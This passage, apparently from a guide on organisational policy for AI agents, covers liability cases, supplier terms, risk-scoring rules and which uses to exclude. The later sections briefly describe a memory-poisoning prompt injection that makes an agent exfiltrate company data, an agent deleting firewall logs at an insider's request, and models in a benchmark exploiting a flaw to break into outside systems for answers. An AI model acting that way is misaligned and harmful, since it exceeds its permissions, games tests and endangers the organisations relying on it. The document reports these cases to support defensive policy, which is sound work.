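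In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, with no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

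The case is a weak precedent. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts, even in British Columbia. The case also concerned false information from software that could only provide information. But the central argument carries over to agents. If a company cannot disown what its chatbot tells a customer, it is hard to see how it could disown a refund that its agent promises in an email.

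Contract law determines whether a company must honour a transaction that its agent makes by mistake. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person was aware of the transaction. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that automated programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine, the exchange, had reversed the trades the next day, and the court held that this breached its contract with B2C2, the trader that had profited. The judges decided whether B2C2 had known of the mistake by looking at what its programmer knew when writing the software, since the program could only do what it had been built to do. This reasoning is hard to apply to a language model, whose builder cannot foresee each step. Until courts decide how the law applies to such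 agents, a company should assume that it may have to honour its agent's deals, and limit the agent's authority accordingly.

Discrimination law applies to the ranking agent as it would to a recruiter. If the agent marks down applicants with employment gaps, most of whom are women who took time off to raise children, the employer may have to justify the practice. The employer is still responsible if it bought the tool from a supplier, although the supplier may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue a claim against Workday, a supplier of hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether anyone had discriminated.

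### Limits in supplier terms

A supplier's terms can forbid uses that the law allows. The Salesforce *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bars customers from using its AI in automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a person makes the final decision and considers factors beyond the software's recommendation. Customers must also be open about the AI's role and give the people affected a right to an explanation. These conditions resemble Article 22, but they have no exception for consent or contracts, and they apply to employers in Texas as well as in Dublin. Salesforce forbids such use for payday lending even if a person makes the final decision.

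The same policy requires customers to tell people when they are dealing directly with an automated system, such as an agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product, unless a human is in the loop. A violation is a material breach of the customer's main contract with Salesforce. Salesforce can change the policy by posting a new version, which takes effect immediately, so the customer has to assign someone to check for changes.

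Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives examples of forbidden conduct in *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*. Customers may not use agents to track people's online activities without notice or consent, or to compile profiles based on protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances. The examples do not mention recruitment, but the Irish employer wants its agent to look up every applicant online, where it could easily learn that someone is pregnant or religious and let this affect their score. Anthropic says the list is not exhaustive and its full Usage Policy still applies, so a use that is not listed may still be forbidden.

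An agent may run on one company's platform and use another's model, in which case the organisation should check both sets of terms.

### The resulting rules for the ranking agent

For the Irish employer, the search produces these constraints:

| Source | Constraint on the ranking agent | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, prohibitions | It may not infer applicants' emotions from interviews | In force |
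| AI Act, high-risk duties | Competent overseers, logs, notice to applicants and staff | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person must genuinely consider each rejection, unless an exception applies | In force |
| Discrimination law | The employer must be able to justify criteria that disadvantage a protected group | In force |
| Salesforce's terms | A person decides, considers other factors and can explain the AI's role | Apply if the employer uses Salesforce's AI |
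| Anthropic's terms | No profiles based on protected or sensitive characteristics | Apply if the employer uses Anthropic's models |

The original plan fails on at least two points, the rejections that nobody has considered and the online searches. A rule that the employer could adopt instead might read:

> An agent may score job applications to assist a recruiter, using only what applicants submitted for the job. It may not infer emotions, health or any protected characteristic. A recruiter reads every application before rejecting it, may depart from the score, and records the reason for the decision. We tell applicants about the agent before they apply, and explain its role to anyone who asks. The legal team will review this rule by 1 September 2027, or earlier if the law or a supplier's terms change.

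At three minutes per application, the recruiter would spend thirty hours reading. The employer may decide that scoring no longer saves enough time to justify the legal duties, and use an agent only to organise the CVs and schedule interviews. The Commission's draft would exempt those uses from the high-risk class.

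## Sorting proposed uses by risk

A use that the law and the supplier's terms allow may still be too dangerous, or too trivial to justify an agent. An organisation with dozens of proposals can't debate each one from scratch, so it needs a procedure that leads different assessors to place a use in roughly the same risk tier. The assessor first asks whether the task needs an agent, then considers how much harm the agent could do and how easily, and finally applies a scoring rule. The choice of rule deserves more care than it usually gets, because the same use can fall in the middle tier under one rule and the top tier under another.

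### Whether the task needs an agent

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes, which may carry less risk than giving them to an agent. For example, if a department wants an agent to compile a weekly report, someone should first check whether anyone reads it.

Other tasks need only fixed automation, meaning software that always takes the same steps when it receives the same input. Digital NSW compares the options roughly as follows:

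| | Fixed automation | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suits** | Repeatable steps under fixed rules | A person's own drafting, coding or searching | Work that branches as information changes |
| **Person's role** | Designs the rules and reviews exceptions | Makes the decisions | Sets goals and limits, then supervises |
| **If misapplied** | Breaks when the rules change | Gives wrong answers that nobody checks | Takes wrong actions or runs up unexpected costs |
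| **Governance needed** | Low | Medium | High |

Digital NSW also offers a ten-item checklist. Its items include whether each result determines the next step, whether the input arrives as free text or speech, whether the path is unpredictable, and whether the task is frequent or laborious. If few items apply, the agency should consider simpler automation or a chatbot.

The checklist measures how useful an agent would be, but not how safe. When the steps of a task can't be predicted, the case for using an agent is stronger, but the agent is also more likely to go wrong. The assessor can therefore use the checklist only to reject weak proposals, and has to assess the risk of the others separately.

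The invoice office would tick perhaps four of the ten items. Its invoices arrive as emails and PDFs in many layouts, the work is repetitive, the steps depend on each other, and the office can measure the time it saves. But it has no live data feeds and doesn't need software that starts work unprompted. Digital NSW's example of fixed automation is routing invoices by set rules. The office could ask suppliers to enter invoices in a web form with a purchase order number, and an ordinary program could then match and pay them.

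If suppliers refuse to use the form, the office can still limit the model to the part of the task that needs it. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum* tells agencies to work out which agentic behaviour their goals require, and to break large goals into smaller tasks. Here the model could extract the supplier, amount and order number from each PDF, and a fixed program could do the rest, so the model would no longer choose the steps. The agent policy would still cover this because the model's output determines a payment.

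The comparison should include the cost of mistakes. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for assessing agents and applies it to a fictional bank that wants an assistant to arrange payments. The assistant must match the quality of the bank's existing service without raising the total cost of each resolved request, including failed attempts and corrections. Nobody has yet tested whether the method improves real decisions, but the cost test is sensible. For the invoice office, the total would include the clerk's time approving payments and any time spent recovering money from the wrong supplier.

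A final reason to reject an agent is that nobody can supervise it. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* asks staff to consider whether an agent is the right tool if they cannot maintain effective oversight.

### Factors that raise the impact or likelihood of harm

IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact, meaning how severe a failure would be, and likelihood. It lists five factors that affect impact and five that affect likelihood, and contrasts a safer case with a riskier one for each:

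| Factor | Less risky | Riskier |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
| Domain, including how much error it tolerates | Summarising internal meetings | Executing financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Using only public information | Opening customers' personal data |
| External systems | Using only sandboxed or internal tools | Sending data to outside services, which may leak it or fail under too many requests |
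| Scope of action | Reading a database, or choosing from a few tools | Writing to the database, or operating a whole computer |
| Reversibility | Scheduling meetings | Emailing people outside the organisation |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Autonomy | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Task complexity | Extracting action points from a transcript | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy to outside requests |
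| Exposure to external systems | Reading a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | Reading the open web |
| Outside operation | An agent that the organisation built and can fully inspect | A supplier's agent that reveals little about its workings |
| System complexity | One agent working through steps in order | Several agents that decide together and hand each other work |

External systems appear under both headings because the data an agent sends out can do damage elsewhere and the data it takes in can contain a prompt injection. To assess the risk of prompt injection, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every route untrusted data can take through a system. In the invoice office, a supplier's PDF goes to the inbox and then to the model, where its untrusted text can influence the payment tool. An agent that read only purchase orders written by the company's own staff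 would have no such route.

IMDA warns that changes are harder to reverse when they create obligations. For example, an agent can cancel an order in the company's own system in a second, but the supplier may already have a contract and have sent the goods. Sensitive data is also riskier if the agent has persistent memory, because the agent may carry one customer's details into a later session.

A proposed use is often high-risk on some factors and low-risk on others. In one IMDA case study, agents at Bank of Singapore, a private bank, read clients' tax submissions, property documents and dividend statements, and draft a memo on the source of each client's wealth. The domain and the data are highly sensitive. But the agents only extract, draft and check, they start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and a person validates the result. An assessor who looked only at the domain would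 miss how little these agents can do. The main risk is that they draft a memo that is persuasive but wrong.

IMDA says that its list of factors is not exhaustive, and volume is worth adding. None of the factors directly measures it, although IMDA notes elsewhere that the speed of agents makes errors hard to stop in time. The Government of Canada gives mass emails and bulk updates as examples of how a small mistake can escalate. One mistaken £20 refund does little harm, but an agent that issued 5,000 of them over a weekend would cost the organisation £100,000. The assessor should therefore estimate the total harm an agent could do before anyone noticed, which depends partly on how often its work is checked.

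### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

The Dayos case in IMDA's framework is a rare published example of a company turning such factors into tiers. The agent that replaced its ticketing system, the widely used product ServiceNow, runs on Dayos's own Hero platform. The three questions that Dayos asked about each type of ticket, on severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human oversight, produced these tiers:

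| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolves the ticket. It proposes an action, the employee who asked confirms or objects, and it adjusts until the ticket closes |
| 2: moderate severity, partially reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Checks logs, queries other systems, identifies a probable cause and proposes a fix. An engineer must approve the fix before it runs |
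| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

In the first tier, the agent works without an engineer. It records how it classified each ticket and how confident it was, and a designated reviewer audits a cross-section of these records biweekly. "Biweekly" can mean twice a week or every two weeks, so a policy should state the number of days between audits. Dayos plans to reconsider some third-tier actions as safeguards improve, for example if several agents can reliably check each other's work.

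According to the case study, Dayos retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. This is the company's account of its own system, and it has a commercial interest, as Dayos (2026) announced in January that Hero was generally available for supporting Oracle's business software. The case study reports no error rate for any tier, and the savings figure doesn't account for the cost of running the agent or the engineers' time.

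The method is still useful because Dayos scored types of ticket instead of giving the agent a single score. One agent can therefore reset passwords alone, wait for an engineer before it repairs a connection, and have no access to live releases. The State of Oklahoma classifies the whole agent by the highest level of autonomy it may exercise, on a scale from 0 (observing) to 5 (delegating to other agents). An agent that books meetings by itself is at level 3, while one that recommends how to decide a benefit claim is at level 1, although a bad recommendation could do far more harm than a bad booking. Oklahoma addresses this with a separate list of actions that always need human approval, including any that affect eligibility for benefits.

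Some of Dayos's placements look doubtful. An administrator can reverse a password reset, but if an attacker requested it while posing as the employee, the attacker may have read the employee's email by then. Asking the requester to confirm the reset does not help, because the requester is the attacker. An organisation that copies the three questions should therefore ask whether anyone can undo an action's consequences, as well as the action itself. The case study also puts granting access requests and changing permissions in different tiers without explaining the boundary between them, although granting a request can amount to changing someone's permissions.

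The questions also leave out likelihood. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Dayos's agent handles requests from inside the company, so the omission may matter less than it would for an agent that reads messages from strangers.

### Scoring rules

The case study does not explain how Dayos combined its scores, and an organisation that borrows the questions has to choose a rule. Suppose it scores each use from 1 to 3 on three scales, with a higher number always meaning more risk:

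| Score | Severity | Irreversibility | Difficulty of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inconvenience, or a loss under £500 | One tested step restores everything | A person can check every action properly |
| 2 | A loss of up to £50,000, or a wrong to a customer that staff can put right | Recovery takes effort or someone else's cooperation | A person can check only samples |
| 3 | Serious harm to a person, a breach of the law, or a larger loss | Full recovery is impossible | Nobody can check before the harm occurs |

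Adding the scores for severity, irreversibility and difficulty of oversight can rank a serious risk too low. Totals run from 3 to 9, and the organisation might count 3 or 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium, and 8 or 9 as high. An agent that deletes archived records once they reach a certain age would score 3 for severity, because the law requires the company to keep some of them, and 3 for irreversibility, because nobody can recover a deleted record. It would score 1 for difficulty of oversight, because a person can easily read the list of files before the agent deletes them. The total of 7 puts this use in the middle tier, even though it could permanently destroy legally protected records.

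Under a different rule, the highest single score determines the tier. The deletion agent has a 3, so it goes in the top tier.

Adding the scores fails here because a good score on one scale can offset bad scores on the others. The 1 for oversight means only that a person could check the list, but it lowers the total as if the deletion itself were less harmful, even if the person approves the list without reading it.

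Adding the scores also treats them as quantities, when they only give an order. A 3 is worse than a 1, but not necessarily three times as bad. An agent that scores 2 + 2 + 3 ties with the deletion agent at 7 only because of how the scales are numbered. Numbering them 1, 2 and 5 would keep every category in the same order, but the deletion agent would score 11 and the other agent 9. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales (2021)*, a survey of such pitfalls, argues for replacing these scales with estimated ranges and probabilities.

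Sorting uses by their highest score gives the same order if the levels are renumbered from low to high, but it exaggerates minor risks. An agent that emails the canteen menu to all staff cannot recall the email, so it scores 3 for irreversibility and joins the deletion agent in the top tier. The rule also puts a use with one 3 in the same tier as a use with three. If harmless uses fill the top tier, reviewers have less time for the dangerous ones, and staff learn to enter a 2 when they think the correct score is 3.

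Of the 27 possible combinations of scores, adding the scores puts 4 in the low tier, 19 in the medium and 4 in the high. The highest-score rule puts 1 in the low tier, 7 in the medium and 19 in the high. Real proposals won't spread evenly across the combinations, but each rule tends to put most uses in one tier, which defeats the purpose of having three.

A rule that starts with severity avoids the worst of both. Severity sets the tier, and the other two scores can move it by one step:

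- If severity is 1, the use is low, or medium if both other scores are 3.
- If severity is 2, it is medium, or high if both other scores are 3.
- If severity is 3, it is high, or medium if both other scores are 1.

This puts 8 combinations in the low tier, 10 in the medium tier and 9 in the high tier. The three rules sort some sample uses like this, with the scores in the order severity, irreversibility and difficulty of oversight:

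| Use | Scores | Adding | Highest score | Severity first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking internal meeting rooms | 1, 1, 1 | Low | Low | Low |
| Emailing the canteen menu to all staff | 1, 3, 1 | Medium | High | Low |
| Paying known suppliers up to £5,000 | 2, 2, 1 | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Issuing up to 200 refunds of £20 overnight, with nobody on duty | 2, 2, 3 | Medium | High | Medium |
| Deleting archived records | 3, 3, 1 | Medium | High | High |
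| Moving archived records to a folder that keeps them for a year | 3, 1, 1 | Medium | High | Medium |

The last two rows matter most to a builder. Moving the records to a holding folder is safer than deleting them, because staff have a year to notice a mistake. Neither of the simpler rules lowers the tier for this change, but the severity-first rule lowers it by one, which gives builders a reason to choose the safer design.

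The rule still needs to account for likelihood. A simple way is to raise a use by one tier if its severity is at least 2 and outsiders can write any of the material the agent acts on. This moves the invoice agent from medium to high, which matches its register entry. The entry gives the reason as "because it spends money", but a better reason would be that it spends money based on documents written by outsiders. Whether to forbid a high-tier use is a separate decision, and each tier will also need its own approval route.

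Assessors should count limits that a system enforces, such as a payment cap in the bank's software, but not instructions to the model or untested human checks. They should also score the worst credible outcome rather than the usual one. If most of an agent's payment errors cost £50 but one in a thousand could cost £60,000, the severity is 3.

No scoring rule of this kind is precise. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that little research had rigorously tested whether tables that turn ratings of frequency and severity into priorities improve decisions. Cox found that typical tables could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and could do worse than chance when frequent hazards were mild and rare ones severe. AI agents may well fit that pattern if most of their errors are trivial and a few are disastrous.

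Despite these criticisms, scoring can still be useful to an organisation that would otherwise rely on whoever argues best in a meeting. But the criticisms are a good reason to try the rule on a dozen familiar uses before adopting it, have two people score each proposal separately, and let a reviewer move a use up a tier with a written reason. Where money is the main risk, the organisation can estimate actual losses instead of using scores. Cuneo and colleagues add that a risk score should not automatically determine how independently an agent may act. Two uses in the same tier may need quite different limits.

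### Writing a permitted use

Once a use has a tier, the policy needs to describe what it permits. "Finance may use AI agents to help with invoices" is too vague to enforce, since it would cover an agent that negotiates prices with suppliers. A permitted use should specify the task, data, tools, recipients, limits and expiry. For the invoice agent, it might read:

| Element | Permitted use FIN-014 |
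|---|---|
| Task | Match supplier invoices to purchase orders, pay those that agree and pass the rest to the accounts payable clerk |
| Data | Messages in the invoice inbox, open purchase orders and supplier bank details. No payroll or customer records |
| Tools | Read the inbox, search purchase orders, enter payments. No tool for sending email, deleting messages or editing bank details |
| Recipients | Payments go only to suppliers already on file, at the account on file. Mismatches go only to the clerk |
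| Limits | £5,000 per payment and £20,000 per day. A clerk approves each payment over £1,000, and payments without approval may total no more than £3,000 per day. If the status of a payment is unclear, the agent stops and alerts the clerk |
| Expiry | 30 April 2027, or earlier if the model, tools or permissions change |

Policies often don't specify who may receive the results of an agent's actions, although the same action can be harmless or disastrous depending on the recipient. Permission to read the customer list and permission to send email are each ordinary, but together they let an agent send the list to a competitor. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated. A policy that names the permitted recipients blocks many of these sequences, even if nobody predicted them.

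The daily limits are needed because, with only a limit per payment, an agent could make a hundred wrong payments of £990 without any of them reaching the clerk. The rule about unclear payments guards against paying twice, which may happen if the connection to the bank fails after the agent submits a payment and the agent simply tries again. In the fictional bank described by Cuneo and colleagues, the system has to check what happened to the first payment instead.

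They call the full set of conditions an "Agent Operating Envelope". It includes permitted and prohibited actions, the accounts and counterparties the agent may deal with, how long its mandate lasts, and what would cause the organisation to revoke it. Oklahoma makes agencies document similar details before deployment, and its approval covers only the documented purpose, autonomy, data, tools and actions. An agency that wants its invoice agent to start chasing late deliveries would need a new review.

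A written expiry date has no effect if the agent's credentials still work after it. IMDA recommends limiting authorisations to a set time or a single session, so the administrator should set the agent's access to end when the permitted use does. IMDA also suggests that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a clerk who may approve payments up to £2,000 could not authorise an agent to pay £5,000.

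To keep permitted-use entries to least privilege, the Government of Canada advises departments to limit agents to viewing and drafting by default where possible, and to allow them to send, update or publish only for the step that needs it. It also wants users to see, whenever they use an agent, a short plain-language list of what it can and cannot do. The permitted-use entry can supply most of that list.

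### Lists of allowed and forbidden uses

An organisation can publish its decisions as a list of allowed uses, with everything else forbidden, or as a list of forbidden uses, with everything else allowed. The University of Missouri System's *Responsible Use of AI Tools* takes the first approach by barring staff from enabling an AI tool's agentic features, such as automation, plugins or access to other systems, unless the institution has explicitly approved them.

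A list of forbidden uses is quicker to write and leaves staff free to experiment, but whoever writes it has to foresee every dangerous use. This is harder with agents than with older software, because an agent may reach a forbidden result by a permitted route. An agent barred from making payments could still issue a credit note, extend a customer's credit or order goods that the company must then pay for.

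A list of allowed uses does not depend on such foresight, but it causes delays because even a harmless new use has to wait for someone to assess it. The list can also become outdated. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that an incomplete or outdated list of allowed tools may give agents access to resources or commands beyond what the organisation intended.

Convictional's *AI agent use*, a company's policy for its own staff, tries to limit the delay by letting employees experiment with a tool if approval takes longer than 24 hours. This puts useful pressure on approvers, but it also lets employees proceed without approval when approvers are busy or on holiday. An organisation that copied the rule would be wise to restrict it to approved sandboxes.

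Convictional publishes both kinds of list. Its approved uses include debugging code, drafting documents and analysing data. It prohibits, among other things, agents that run at operating-system level, act autonomously and have access to credentials. The approved uses are broad enough for staff to remember, but "data analysis" could mean adding up last month's sales or examining colleagues' medical records. Convictional relies partly on a separate rule that employees must review an agent's work before it affects customers, colleagues or live systems.

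Many organisations will need both a list of what is approved and a list of what is prohibited, because the two serve different purposes. Oklahoma lets agents use only explicitly approved tools and systems, and also prohibits certain conduct, such as posing as a human or bypassing access controls. The prohibitions apply to every agent, so an official who approves a new use cannot waive them by accident. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends both lists of approved tools and explicit "do-not-do" rules.

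A policy with two lists has to say what happens when they conflict and when neither applies. A workable clause would be:

> Agents may be used only as described in a current permitted use. The list of excluded uses overrides every permitted use. A use that appears on neither list is not allowed until we have assessed it. We aim to assess low-risk proposals within two working days, but a missed deadline does not count as approval.

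Someone must also keep the lists current. The University of Guelph's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Guideline* (2026) includes a table of permitted and unauthorised uses that the university intends to update as new uses appear. Rejected proposals are worth adding to the lists too, with the score and the reason for rejection, so that the next person with the same idea can see what would have to change, such as moving items to a holding folder instead of deleting them.

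## Deciding which critical uses to exclude

Paying suppliers and shutting down a power station could both fall in the high tier, so an organisation also has to decide which high-tier uses to forbid. The main candidates for exclusion are critical uses, which a policy can define by the worst credible result of a failure. A use is critical if a failure could:

- kill or seriously injure someone
- wrongly deprive someone of liberty, livelihood, benefits or other legal rights
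- interrupt an essential service, such as electricity, water, emergency care or payments
- cause a loss that the organisation could neither absorb nor reverse

Defining critical uses by sector would be simpler but less accurate, because an agent that books meeting rooms in a hospital is not critical, while one that controls the fire doors in an ordinary office block is. The policy should state the amount of loss that counts as critical, since £500,000 could ruin a small charity but not a bank. The invoice agent is high-tier but not critical, as long as the banking system enforces the agent's limit of £20,000 a day.

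### The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks

The six cyber agencies behind the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance give the strictest official advice. They tell organisations to use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give it broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies consider security practices, evaluation methods and standards immature. Until these mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

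This advice makes more sense as a default, which an organisation needs good reasons and stronger safeguards to depart from, than as a strict rule. Read literally, it would rule out the invoice agent, which handles confidential bank details. But the agencies also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if organisations used agents only for low-risk work, and they advise deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with" low-risk tasks.

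A later Australian statement supports this reading. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent body of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, responded to an incident during a cybersecurity benchmark test of OpenAI's models. To get the benchmark's answers, the models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. The directorate still encouraged organisations to adopt agents in a measured way, starting with lower-risk uses and giving agents more autonomy only as assurance matures. It expects agents to become a powerful aid to cyber defenders.

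An organisation can forbid specific actions in a critical field, such as cyber defence, without banning agents from the whole field. Suppose an agent detects ransomware on a laptop at three in the morning. If it disconnects the laptop by mistake, an employee loses an hour's work, but if it waits for a person's approval, the attack may spread to every other machine. But disconnecting a hospital's entire network could interrupt emergency care. A policy could therefore allow agents to disconnect single laptops but not the whole network.

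The advice is firmer for operational technology, the systems that control physical processes at sites such as dams and chemical plants. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and eight other agencies, warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. A model may invent plausible data, and operators may act on it. If AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices. The AI may also respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements.

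The nine agencies accept some uses of AI in such plants. One fictional example is a system that reads a generator's sensor data and tries to predict failures thirty days ahead, so that staff can schedule repairs. The agencies list premature replacement of equipment as the risk, although a missed failure could be worse. They also prefer sending data out of the control network to giving AI lasting access to that network. An exclusion could follow the same design by letting the agent read a copy of the data and recommend maintenance, but giving it no connection through which it could operate the generator.

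### Excluding a level of autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue for excluding fully autonomous agents, whatever their use. They describe five levels of autonomy, from software whose model output does not affect what the program does next to a fully autonomous agent, which can write and run its own code beyond predefined limits. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for example, block communication with outsiders. A fully autonomous agent might write code that gets around the block.

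"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" compares benefits and risks under fourteen values, including privacy, safety and efficiency, and concludes that risks to people grow as users give up control. It also cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

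The analysis does not measure how often agents fail at each level of autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but accept that some benefits, such as efficiency, may increase with autonomy. They acknowledge that supporters of full autonomy hope it could compensate for human error, and that supporters of artificial general intelligence hope it could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They reply that even very capable systems should remain under some human control.

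This argument only partly helps in deciding which uses to exclude, because a use can be dangerous at any level of autonomy. An agent that follows a fixed procedure can still open a dam's gates at the wrong time, while one that writes its own code in a sealed sandbox may be harmless. The argument better supports a rule about how agents are built, such as forbidding them to run code outside limits that a separate system enforces.

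### Irreversible harm

When an agent makes a reversible mistake, the organisation can correct both the result and the agent, but if a mistake kills someone, whatever the organisation learns comes too late for that person. This is a strong reason to exclude uses where the harm would be both severe and permanent. Permanence alone is not enough, because even a trivial action, such as sending an email about the canteen menu, can be impossible to undo.

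Often only one step of a task is irreversible. An agent that helps a company buy a building could compare surveys, check the seller's documents and draft the contract, and people can correct any mistakes in that work. Signing the contract commits the company to the purchase. Forbidding the agent to sign removes most of the danger and keeps most of the benefit, so the assessor should look for an irreversible step that can be forbidden before excluding the whole task.

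### Manipulation through untrusted input

Attackers search for the rare input that makes an agent misbehave, so an agent that handles ordinary cases well may still be unsafe. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), on the personal agent OpenClaw, describes an attack on an agent's long-term memory. The attacker plants two instructions that look unrelated. The first is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and the second is to export any such collection to an external backup. Each seems reasonable, but when the agent next prepares a report, it sends the company's data to the attacker.

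Insiders can also manipulate an agent. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

Defences against prompt injection are improving. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had achieved the best result so far on an outside benchmark. But that result does not show that the model can resist every attack, and an attacker who stands to gain enough can keep trying.

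The argument for excluding a use is strong if the agent can both read material that an attacker could write and take a critical action. Removing either condition may make exclusion unnecessary. For example, one agent could read messages from the public but not operate anything, while the system that operates equipment accepts only a few fixed commands from trained staff.

### Unclear accountability

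The Australian Cyber Security Centre also describes several agents that work together to approve payments or update records. One plans, another retrieves information and a third carries out the task. When the result is wrong, the organisation struggles to find out which agent or design choice caused it, because the logs are fragmentary and the agents' reasoning is opaque.

The difficulty of telling who caused an AI agent's mistake is a weaker reason to exclude a use than it looks. An organisation can name an owner who answers for the result whatever caused it, and the Air Canada case suggests that a company remains liable for what its software tells people. The same difficulty can arise when a human committee makes the decision.

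The argument is much stronger when the organisation owes someone an explanation. If a department refuses a disability benefit, the claimant needs the actual reason in order to challenge the refusal. An agent can write a convincing reason for any decision, but IMDA warns that the reasoning a model displays may not faithfully explain what it did. An organisation that cannot reconstruct the actual reason for such a decision should not let an agent make it.

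### Loss of staff skill

CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety information that the AI has also missed. Losing these skills matters most where the emergency plan is to return to manual control, because operators who have not run a water plant by hand for three years may be unable to do so when the agent fails.

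The agencies describe the decline in staff skills as a risk but do not measure how quickly it happens. The organisation can reduce this risk without excluding the use, for example by having staff handle one case in ten without the agent and practise a full manual shutdown twice a year. If it is unwilling to pay for that practice, the case for exclusion is stronger, because staff will not have rehearsed the fallback.

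### Failure rates too low to measure

For some critical uses, even one failure in 10,000 cases would be too many. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less often than this takes about 30,000 independent test cases without a single failure, which is far more testing than most organisations expect.

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each case, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that it completes n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

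(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the agent needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure during the test raises that number to about 47,000.

An agent that fails once in 10,000 cases on average would have a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-trial test. If each result takes a person five minutes to check, the full test takes 2,500 hours of checking, well over a year's work for one employee.

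The result also depends on conditions that tests of agents often fail to meet:

- The trials must be independent. Running the same 300 test cases a hundred times does not count as 30,000 trials.
- They must resemble real work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that current evaluations only partly capture real conditions, and that agents may behave differently when someone is testing them.
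- The testers must recognise every failure. A wrong medical dose that looks plausible could pass as a success.
- The agent must stay the same. If the supplier replaces the model, the organisation can no longer assume that the old results apply.
- Nobody must be choosing inputs to make the agent fail. The bound describes ordinary cases and does not cover deliberate attacks.

Live experience also provides too few cases of rare events. If a plant needs an emergency shutdown twice a year, the organisation has to rely on simulations.

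### Estimating the expected loss

The organisation can estimate the expected loss per case by multiplying the failure rate by the size of the loss. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a £50 million loss each time it handles a case. The expected loss is £5,000 per case. If the agent saves £200 of staff time per case, the organisation loses £4,800 on average each time it uses the agent.

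This calculation assumes that the failure rate is known and is the same for every case, that each failure costs the full £50 million, that there are no smaller losses, and that staff doing the same work would never cause such a loss. If staff fail once in 20,000 cases, their expected loss is £2,500 per case, so the agent adds £2,500 to the expected loss per case, which is still far more than it saves.

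The calculation also assumes that the organisation cares only about the average, which is rarely true when a loss could be this large. If the agent handles 1,000 cases a year and failures are independent, the chance of at least one £50 million loss is about 10%. One such loss could bankrupt a company with £30 million in reserves long before it had handled enough cases for its results to approach the average. Failures may also occur in clusters, because a single fault can affect every case the agent handles that week.

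Before testing, the organisation can estimate how many clean trials, n, would justify the use. If a failure costs L and the agent saves b per case, a cautious organisation can treat the upper bound, 3/n, as the true failure rate and require the saving to exceed the expected loss, which gives n > 3L/b. With a £50 million loss and a £200 saving, the agent would need more than 750,000 clean trials. An agent that issues £20 refunds and saves £2 on each would need only about 30. The formula doesn't account for staff errors, so using it may exclude an agent that is safer than the people it would replace.

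### Replies to the case for exclusion

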